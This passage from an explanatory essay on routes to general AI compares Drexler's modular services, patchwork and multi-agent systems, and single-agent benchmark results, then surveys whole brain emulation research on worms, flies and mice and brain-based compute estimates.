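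To test the steps, suppose a museum wants to hear a wax phonograph cylinder from the 1890s that is too mouldy to play, and nobody has built a service for this. The first step seems to hold, because the task has a clear end and a useful result. Raising a child or running a company for thirty years would be a harder case, though Drexler thinks practical tasks either have natural limits or can be divided into parts that do.

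The system must then detect that the collection has no suitable service. Drexler suggests turning each request into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar lists, and doing the same for each service. The system compares the directions in which the lists point. With only two numbers per list, a request at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.80 against a service at (1, 0) and 0.96 against one at (0.6, 0.8), so the system chooses the second service. Alibaba uses this method to match customers to products among billions of items. If even the best score is low, the collection has no suitable service for the request. For the cylinder, the nearest services might restore old photographs or clean up noisy recordings, and neither can turn pictures of a mouldy groove into sound.

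So the work passes to a development service. It could adapt a similar service or train a new one, but it needs training examples, and nobody has recordings of mouldy cylinders paired with the sound they should make. One solution is to scan cylinders in good condition, play them, and add simulated mould to the scans. A development service that follows a fixed procedure for gathering existing examples wouldn't find this solution. A service that could find it would be reasoning well about an unfamiliar problem, which is very close to what many people mean by general intelligence.

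This is the weakest point in the argument, because developing a service is a task that might require a general system. Drexler replies that development divides into smaller jobs, such as recommending a network design or choosing an algorithm, and that a high-level development service would mostly delegate and coordinate them. He may be right, but this is a claim about how research works, which the definition of a service can't settle. He also expects people to build general agents eventually unless somebody prevents it, since a comprehensive set of services could build one on request.

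The time it takes to develop a new service also matters. Drexler accepts that a new service will be slow and expensive the first time anyone uses it. If the museum gets its recording after two months of scanning and training, the collection of services has passed a test of what it can eventually do. It would score much lower on Chollet's measure, which penalises a system for the practice it needed.

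Specialised services can also be too expensive for rare tasks. Suppose a specialised service costs $10,000 to develop and 10 cents per job afterwards, while a general model costs $2 per job and needs no development. The specialist becomes cheaper after about 5,300 jobs, but the museum has only one cylinder. If people's requests include many different tasks this rare, it makes sense to use specialists for common tasks and a general model for the rest. The general model then supplies much of the system's generality. Drexler's best answer is that automation will make development cheap. At $10 per new service, the specialist would pay for itself after six jobs.

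### Competition from general models

Richard Ngo, who later proposed the t-AGI scale, discussed the idea with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. One objection in his *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) comes from his experience of writing them. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how to split this work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. Fodor had the same worry about belief, since anything may be relevant to anything else.

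Drexler answers that most bodies of knowledge have little to do with one another from day to day. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and salespeople, and its managers need to know only a little of what each of them knows. Knowledge does divide this way in a chemical company, but it divides less neatly in an essay, and probably in a lot of research too.

Ngo accepts that an AGI might have modules, but he objects to modules whose roles and connections people have to specify, or at least understand. Researchers had repeatedly found that end-to-end training, in which one process adjusts a whole system to produce the right final output, beat designs with hand-made parts. He suggests that we aren't clever enough to know what the best parts are.

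Drexler has two replies to this. First, he argues that nobody can say what end-to-end training would mean for a system that has to do everything, because conversation and driving have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. Second, he thinks that training on one task misses things that a component with broader training would pick up. Children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a car trained only on roads may be badly prepared for a child who runs into the road after a ball. A separate component that models human behaviour could learn how children behave in playgrounds and supply that information to the car.

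The playground example is convincing, but it supports broad training at least as much as it does separate components. A single large model that had learned about both roads and playgrounds would have the same advantage. Matthew Barnett made a related criticism in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). He thought the report had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on a huge range of data and then adapt to many uses. The report gave him the impression of a world where developers train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler might not have intended this.

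In 2019 Drexler found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. This is easier to imagine now that one model can solve research-level mathematics problems, write software, operate a computer and discuss philosophy. Ngo had guessed that services needing similar faculties would merge because sharing those faculties is efficient, and this is more or less what happened for work done through text and computers.

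Drexler was more accurate about the software around the models. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he points out that systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestration, the job of directing those components, has become central. But many of the components are now copies of a general model with different instructions and tools. They are specialised only in their current task and could be given a different one.

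Ngo also asks what would direct the modules. Combining them to perform an unfamiliar task requires a broad understanding of the world, so the overseer may have to be general. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If he is right, they disagree only about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one. So far, the overseer has usually been a unified general model.

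### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take AGI to be a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that a network of agents could reach that level before any single agent does. Each agent would fall short of AGI but have skills or tools that others lacked, and the agents would pass each task to whichever of them was best placed to do it.

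In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One agent takes the request and directs a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first summarises the results.

Drexler mostly describes systems that developers build on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues, who cite him as a forerunner, focus more on a network that becomes general without anyone intending it. Companies have a reason to use many agents because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs. Shared communication standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, make it easier for one company's agent to find and use another's. Skills might accumulate in the network gradually, or a better orchestrator might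 suddenly make much better use of existing skills. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, with no obvious moment of arrival.

The example is less persuasive than it looks because the four agents differ mainly in their tools, and someone could give all the tools to one of them. The hypothesis is interesting only if a single agent with every tool would still fail, for example because its context window is limited or because training improved one skill at the expense of others. When Tomašev and colleagues were writing, they could point out that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Individual agents still have gaps, but a network has less to add, and a single system might well close the remaining gaps first.

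The economic argument holds up better against this objection. Even if one model could do everything, people would still send easy jobs to cheaper ones. But this is as much a reason to expect a mixed economy of agents after AGI as before it, so it doesn't show whether the mixed economy or AGI would come first.

### The cost of joints

Dividing a job among components creates hand-offs, which can go wrong. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each of which succeeds 98% of the time. If failures are independent and any failure ruins the job, a single agent has a 0.98^20, or about 67%, chance of success. A team with one component per step also has 19 hand-offs. If each hand-off has a 1% chance of losing or garbling something important, the team's chance of success drops to about 55%.

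Checking changes the picture a great deal. Suppose that something checks each step, catches a share c of the errors, and has the component try once more whenever it finds one. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance of getting through a step becomes

p + (1 − p) × c × p

With p = 0.98 and c = 0.9, this is about 99.8%, which raises the chance of completing all 20 steps from 67% to 95%. The table compares some other arrangements, leaving out the losses where the parts connect.

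| Arrangement | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No checks | 67% |
| One perfect check at the end, then one fresh start if needed | 89% |
| Check after each step catches half of errors, one retry | 81% |
| Check after each step catches 90% of errors, one retry | 95% |
| Check after each step catches all errors, one retry | 99% |
| The same perfect check, but half of errors recur on every attempt | 82% |

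Checking after each step works better than checking only at the end, and it wastes less work. With a perfect check after every step, the team carries out about 20.4 steps on average, compared with 26.6 if it has to start again from the beginning. This is an advantage of modular systems, because the boundaries between modules are obvious places to put checks. The checks also take work, and on a short job they may take more than the job itself.

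The last row of the table is probably the most realistic warning. Retrying helps when errors are random, but a component that can't do a step will fail every time, so no number of retries would raise the success rate in that example above 82%. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that many failures are of this kind, since the model failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its 50% time horizon. A different component might succeed where the first can't, which is the best reason to use components that really differ. A checker built from the same model may also miss the same errors.

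### One agent against several

A team of agents usually uses more computation than one agent, so a fair comparison has to control for that. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, tried to do so in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that involve using tools over many steps. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design.

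The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that hands out work and reviews it. The agents in a decentralised team debate one another, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. All the designs had the same tools and instructions. The single agent got more rounds of work so that its total matched each team's.

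| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web browsing | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
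| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Every kind of team did much better than a single agent at financial analysis and much worse at planning. Averaged over all the benchmarks, teams were 0.3% worse in relative terms, but the results vary so widely that the average is almost no use to a designer. The results for software and command-line tasks are uncertain because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

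Records of the agents' actions help to explain the difference. Financial analysis splits up naturally. In one run, an agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at effects on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. This is close to the example Tomašev and colleagues give, and is good evidence that such teams can be worth having. In the Minecraft task, which was to craft items from a recipe, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. In a centralised team, only the third agent's work was necessary, because the first was assigned to research the recipe, which could be looked up instantly, and the second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

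Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If that holds, better models will gradually remove the reason for using teams on existing tasks, though people will presumably give the models harder ones. The threshold isn't strict, since decentralised teams slightly improved on a single agent's 63% success rate at office tasks. Their formula for predicting success rates explained only about 36% of the variation in held-out results when it used just the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents. Adding all the measures of coordination raised this to 37%. The formula was better at choosing between designs, picking the best one in 87% of held-out cases.

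Kim and colleagues say that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates, derived from the agents' records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They don't measure how often teams fail. Independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks overall and single agents on 46.6%, so the teams' failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high.

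The same number of rounds can also involve different amounts of text. The researchers report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to reach the same performance. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore have come from more computation.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set a stricter limit by giving one agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens. The tasks were factual questions that require several linked steps, like finding the birthplace of the founder of the company that built a certain bridge. Here are the average scores over two sets of questions and four models:

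| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debating team | Ensemble with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no system can do much reasoning, and some teams scored higher than the single agent. With 1,000 tokens the single agent was clearly better, and with 10,000 most teams nearly matched it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to these averages, usually doing better on the harder questions when it debated with itself. With 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% that way and 41.9% as a single agent.

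Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that the single agent can read, and M the message that one team member writes for the next. Since the message comes from C, it can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Suppose the answer depends on two yes-or-no facts, and the message mentions only one. An agent that sees both facts gets the answer right, but one that sees only the message has to guess the other fact and will be wrong half the time.

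The theorem assumes an ideal reader, but real models get lost in long or messy material. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text that one of the models, Qwen3, had to read. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single agent, but when they only added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead. The theorem also applies less to agents that search different places. Three agents reading three sets of filings bring together material that no single agent already had, which may be why the teams in Kim and colleagues' work did so well at finance.

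The individual answers suggest that a team could also be useful alongside a single agent. On 1,175 of the harder questions, with 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 389 right alone (33%) and 337 right as a sequential team (29%). But the team correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, so a judge that always chose the better of the two answers would have scored 39%. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things in its reasoning, which helped it find some answers but misled it on others. In 23 cases it found the right answer but left it out of its final reply.

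Neither experiment fully tests the idea of building a general system from specialised parts, because each team consisted of copies of one model. Copies can divide up the work, but they have the same strengths and blind spots. The results show how much overhead coordination adds, and that this overhead can be worthwhile when the work splits up easily. A test of patchwork AGI would have to combine agents with different abilities and compare the group with the best single agent, given the same tools and budget.

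### Model or system

If a collection of parts can count as generally intelligent, testers have to decide what belongs to the collection. A laboratory with several narrow programs doesn't yet have a general intelligence, because a person who chooses the right program for each task is supplying part of the intelligence. The laboratory would have a better claim if it added a router, even a small one, that sent each unfamiliar task to the right program without help.

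Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, partly because developers often don't disclose what is inside a product. They also point out that brains have modules with different but connected functions. Having modules therefore can't disqualify a machine from general intelligence.

Their worry that a calculator would then make a person count as more intelligent also applies to other tools. If a memory test asks about historical events and the system looks them up on the internet, the test measures how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues think testers will have to settle such questions test by test. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools the AI is expected to use.

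I think the answer depends on which criterion the test is for. An employer wants the accounts done and has no reason to take the calculator away, so a criterion based on work should apply to the whole system. For a criterion based on learning, the answer depends on what the tool contributes. A calculator adds one narrow skill, and its user still has to know when to multiply. A harness that preserves a model's reasoning, like the one that helped Astra so much on ARC-AGI-3, is useful for nearly any long task, so it seems fair to count it as part of the machine. If a harness contains hints about a particular test, its designers have done some of the learning themselves, and Chollet would count those hints as prior knowledge.

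People are the most awkward component to assess, because a program that forwarded every difficult question to a human expert could pass almost any test of mental ability. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that uses people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set the goals itself and gave people only narrow or physical jobs. Allowing physical jobs seems reasonable if the criterion covers only mental work. But a narrow job, such as deciding whether a proof is correct, can require a lot of intelligence, so testers should either exclude human help or report how much the system used.

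Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental abilities. This defines what to measure but not which agents belong to the network. An open market of agents changes from day to day as companies add and withdraw them. Testers would therefore have to specify the agents, the router and the budget before revealing the tasks, and the result would apply only to that combination.

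## Copying the brain in a computer

Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Anyone who assembles a general system from parts has to decide which parts it needs, but emulation seems to avoid that decision. If an ordinary adult is generally intelligent, then so is a faithful copy of that adult's brain, and the engineers who make the copy don't have to define general intelligence or understand how the brain produces it.

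Copying a brain is a shortcut only for criteria that an ordinary adult meets. No single person outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, so a perfect copy of one person would not be AGI under OpenAI's charter, and would fall even further short of AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence. A large collection of copied specialists, running faster than the originals, might do better, but someone would still have to choose the criterion.

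### What the argument assumes

The standard account comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. They distinguish emulating a system from simulating it. Suppose a brain is in state x(t), and a rule f turns that state and the current input I into the next state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

The brain's output is O(t) = g(x(t)), where x(t) is its state. Another system simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the brain if its state also changes by the same rule f, perhaps with the states labelled differently. A digital clock simulates a pendulum clock because both show the right time, but only a model of the gears would also show what happens when a tooth breaks.

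The argument for emulation assumes that a person's mental abilities come from the physical workings of the brain. Dualists deny this, and some people who accept it doubt that a copy would be conscious. That doubt matters to anyone hoping to live on as a copy, but most criteria for AGI concern what a machine can do. Sandberg and Bostrom do not need a strong metaphysical assumption to argue that an emulation could hold down a job.

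A more practical objection is that the brain does not produce behaviour alone. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map of the fly's nervous system in which many local circuits together coordinate behaviour, with less central control than researchers had supposed. Sandberg and Bostrom expected to need a simulated body as well as a brain. They estimated that simulating the body would take around 10^14 operations per second, a tiny fraction of their estimates for the brain. Working out how to connect the body to the brain has turned out to be harder than supplying that computation.

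The argument also assumes that a computer can carry out whatever the brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed program can prove, so their brains must use physics that no computer can reproduce. Most logicians think Penrose's argument fails because it assumes that mathematicians can know their own reasoning to be consistent. A milder objection is that the brain may be chaotic. Rounding errors would then grow until the copy and the original did different things. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this, noting that even three neurons can behave chaotically. But because real brains work despite random noise, Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the copy stay within the range of what the original might have done.

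Sandberg and Bostrom's most important assumption is what they call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, what happens matters only through its average effect. For example, one can copy a computer's behaviour by tracking bits and ignoring the currents that carry them. In turbulent water, by contrast, small eddies keep affecting large ones. The brain could be more like the water. Experimenters have changed an animal's decision about what it sensed by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances sometimes grow. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if the brain has no suitable cut-off, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They think experiments will have to settle whether it has one, by modelling small pieces of brain at several levels of detail and checking which models still behave correctly.

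### From tissue to a running model

Technicians first preserve a dead brain chemically, then cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The workshop participants thought each point in the image should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

Software then aligns the images, corrects distortions and follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice. It also finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. One mistake in tracing a long fibre can attach hundreds of synapses to the wrong cell, so people still have to check the software's work.

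A connectome shows how neurons are connected but lacks most of the values needed to simulate them. It might show that one neuron has 12 synapses onto another without showing how strong they are or how quickly they act. Modellers have to infer these values from the cells' appearance, from recordings of living brains, or from experiments on similar cells. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what is missing, including synaptic delays and each neuron's electrical properties.

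The model then has to run, exchanging signals with a simulated body. Finally, researchers must validate it, and Sandberg and Bostrom wanted them to do this at every stage. For example, researchers could generate artificial tissue whose wiring they know and see whether the software recovers that wiring. For a whole animal, they could train it before scanning and check whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to.

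None of this requires a theory of intelligence. It does require a good understanding of neurons, if only to know which details to record.

### How much detail, and how much computing

Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail and give estimates for running a human brain in real time at eight of them, which the table shows. The dates are the earliest at which they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. The earlier date assumes that prices follow the trend in supercomputers, and the later one assumes they follow the trend in ordinary computers.

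| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and each synapse's state | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
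| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^30 | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

The estimates differ so much because finer models track more things and update them more often. Level 6 has about 10^18 quantities, each updated 10,000 times a second at 1,000 operations per update, for a total of 10^25 operations a second. Level 10 has 10^25 molecules, each updated 10^15 times a second. It requires 10^18 times as much computation as level 6, with a factor of 10^11 coming from the shorter time steps and 10^7 from the larger number of things tracked.

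Most people at the workshop expected emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Levels 4 to 6 alone span a ten-million-fold range in required computing power, and nobody can narrow that range much without finding out where scale separation occurs.

The optimistic dates have not held up well. In 2022, Frontier, which cost about $600 million, became the first supercomputer to pass 10^18 operations per second on the standard benchmark. But computing has not been the main obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have already run networks of very simplified neurons, approaching the size of a human brain, on large clusters of graphics processors. These networks were not copies of anybody's brain, because nobody has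 the data to make one.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with around 300 neurons. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work, and have since mapped the connectomes of about ten more worms. A laptop can easily run a network of this size. Yet decades passed without anyone emulating the worm, so emulation must need more than a connectome.

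The volunteer project OpenWorm has been building a digital worm since 2011, and its model can reproduce basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, connects 136 model neurons to a body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements affect what the neurons sense next. The simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Zanichelli and colleagues call BAAIWorm a significant advance, but it covers under half of the worm's neurons and one kind of behaviour, while real worms also learn, sleep and search for food.

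Some of the missing information is chemical. In 2023 researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release substances that act on cells they have no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules of this kind, and no worm model includes them. This suggests that a sufficient model of the worm has to include chemical signals, which is closer to level 6 than to level 4, but it doesn't refute scale separation.

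Another group ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what each worm's neurons would do next. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. The group's results imply that predicting 180 time steps ahead, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### The fly

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and models of the fly work better for some purposes. A complete connectome of a female fly's brain appeared in 2024. In September 2026 an international team published one for a male, with 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The male connectome includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands to the body.

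Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female fruit fly connectome into a running model of 127,400 "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Incoming signals raise or lower a neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses, and the voltage drifts back to −52 millivolts between signals. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Every neuron has the same properties, and the researchers adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse.

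The model is crude, but when researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. To check that the wiring was responsible, they shuffled the connection strengths at random. The motor neuron fired in every run with the real connectome but in only one of 100 shuffled versions.

The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which biologists had thought attracted flies to food, would suppress feeding except when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on live flies confirmed both parts of this prediction.

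Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were right. This figure somewhat overstates the model's predictive ability. For 106 of the predictions, the researchers tested whether activating a type of neuron would extend the proboscis. For 92 of those types it does not, so always answering "no" would have been right 87% of the time. The model did better, identifying ten of the 14 types that do extend it and wrongly including one that does not. On the other 58 predictions, it was right 84% of the time.

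The model failed where one would expect from its simplifications. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so it cannot show what happens when one neuron inhibits another that is normally active. It also leaves out neuropeptides, hunger, learning, the shapes of neurons and the direct electrical connections between them. The model is good evidence that wiring explains a lot about simple reflexes, but we can infer much less from it about an animal that learns.

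In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu is now head of engineering, released a video of this brain model controlling a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's description of the fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust from its antennae, and eating. Eon's own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, but of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain, only a handful control the body, acting like a steering wheel and an accelerator. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and the team set the links between neurons and controllers by hand. Eon calls the visual signals "somewhat 'decorative'" because they hardly affect what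 the fly does.

It is unclear how much of the walking came from the fly's brain. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's connectome to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the result walked like a real fly. A worm has no legs, so the ability to walk on six of them came from the trained network rather than the connectome.

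Eon's fly at least uses a model of a fly's brain, and some of its feeding and grooming relies on circuits that Shiu and colleagues had tested. But its realistic walk is no evidence that the brain is a faithful copy. In *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in this way might make it walk too. Shiu partly agreed, saying the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" might be a better name. The obvious control is to shuffle the connectome and see whether the behaviour persists, as Shiu and his colleagues had done for feeding.

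The male connectome led to another round of demonstrations in September, in which virtual flies played video games. Mineault looked at those whose code he could find and concluded that most did not use the connectome to turn sensory input into movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained heavily on one track and could not play others.

### The mouse and the human

No one has mapped the whole brain of a mammal at the level of synapses. The MICrONS project reconstructed a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is roughly as many neurons as a fly has, in 0.2% of a mouse's brain. The project is unusually useful because the researchers first recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare the neurons' connections with their activity. The largest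 human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, contains some 16,000 neurons, but people had fully checked only 104 of them by the time of the 2025 report.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The raw images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

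Recording a living brain is harder than imaging a preserved one, and extra money and time help less. Technicians can image a preserved brain over years, but they must measure a living one as it works, and light and electrodes reach only so far into it. The most complete simultaneous recording with single-neuron detail covers about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then use that knowledge to fill in the parameters of larger brains. The plan is reasonable, but it assumes that rules learned from flies and fish also hold for mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

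Other projects model the brain without mapping its wiring. In autumn 2026, the startup Exin connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to a live mouse for three nights, according to *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude chose images and sounds, predicted the mouse's response, compared it with the real one and updated a model, running 2,185 trials on the third night. The predictions improved each night, but single responses and responses to new kinds of stimulus remained hard to predict. A Stanford group plans to build a digital twin of the human brain, trained on data collected over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A model like Exin's is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because it predicts what a brain will do without copying how the brain does it.

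### What a successful copy would have to match

Sandberg and Bostrom list several standards of success. A functional emulation produces brain-like activity, such as waking and sleeping rhythms. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do. An individual emulation resembles one person's brain more than anyone else's and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Higher standards require a copy that can fill a person's social role, is conscious, or counts as the same person.

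A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. The networks trained on worm recordings match neural activity for a while but produce no behaviour. The digital sphinx behaves like a fly even though nothing in its connectome resembles a fly's brain.

The human cases are hypothetical but matter more for AGI. Suppose a scan captures the general layout of a woman's brain but blurs the strengths of individual synapses, so the engineers fill in typical values. The copy might be able to learn a language or a trade, yet remember nothing of her life. It would fail as a copy of her but still count as generally intelligent under a criterion based on learning.

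Suppose engineers copy every synapse in a woman's brain correctly but leave out the processes that change synapses. The copy knows her children's names, tells the same jokes she did and could fool her friends for an hour, but by the next day it has forgotten the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it the same zero for long-term memory storage that they gave GPT-5. Engineers who judged the copy by asking her old friends to talk to it could miss this failure.

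Sandberg and Bostrom count a copy of a brain as successful even if it runs slower than the original. But a copy running at a thousandth of the original's speed would take 11 months to do eight hours of work, so no employer would want it, however faithful it was.

For general intelligence, the relevant standard is the species-generic one. It is easier to meet than the standard for copying an individual in one respect, because errors that erase a memory may not harm the ability to learn. But it is no easier to test, because researchers who want to know whether the copy has the full range of human abilities need a list of those abilities. They therefore still need the tests of faculties and work that emulation seemed to make unnecessary. They could skip these tests only if they had shown, probably in animals, that their method copies brains reliably.

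### The brain as a yardstick

Many forecasts of AGI estimate how much computing the brain does and predict when machines will match it, without assuming that anyone will copy the brain. The computing needed to emulate a brain is a different quantity. For comparison, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes millions of operations for each sum, while a computer can do the sum itself in one.

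Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counts the signals passing through the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each synapse passes 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average, and he allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. After comparing several methods, he thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be necessary. AI Impacts (2015) had estimated how fast the brain moves information and converted this to operations per second using the ratio between the two in computers, which gave about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

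Most of these figures are below the 10^18 to 10^25 that Sandberg and Bostrom's preferred levels require, as one would expect if much of what neurons do is housekeeping that a different design could omit. The figures also don't cover how to write the software.

Cotra tried to fill that gap in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" by estimating the computation needed to train a transformative AI. Her lowest anchor, about 10^24 operations, was the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, taken as 10^15 operations per second for about 10^9 seconds (32 years). Her highest, about 10^41, was all the computation nervous systems have done over the course of evolution. She put most weight on estimates in between, based on training a roughly brain-sized neural network, and arrived at a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

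The lifetime anchor, taken at face value, was too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, some 20 times the anchor. GPT-4 was released in 2023 and did not transform the economy. Cotra had expected the anchor to be too low and gave it little weight. No training run has come near the evolution anchor, so it remains untested.

Her assumption about algorithms has proved less accurate. She expected the computing needed for a given result to halve roughly every two or three years. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. From 2020 to 2026, algorithms would become four to eight times as efficient at her rate, but about 500 times as efficient at theirs, if it continued. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by these gains, would then have grown much faster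 than she assumed.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. We can't yet say 2050 was wrong, because AI has not produced the growth her definition requires. But her ten-year forecast for a self-sufficient AI population suggests she now expects that growth much sooner.

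## Imitating human behaviour and judgement

Behavioural simulation reproduces what people say or choose without copying how their brains produce it. It needs no brain scans, and language models already learn from a vast record of human writing. But a copy of someone's behaviour may lack abilities that a copy of their brain would have. How much it lacks depends on which behaviour it has to match and who checks the match.

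### Turing's criterion and its recent runs

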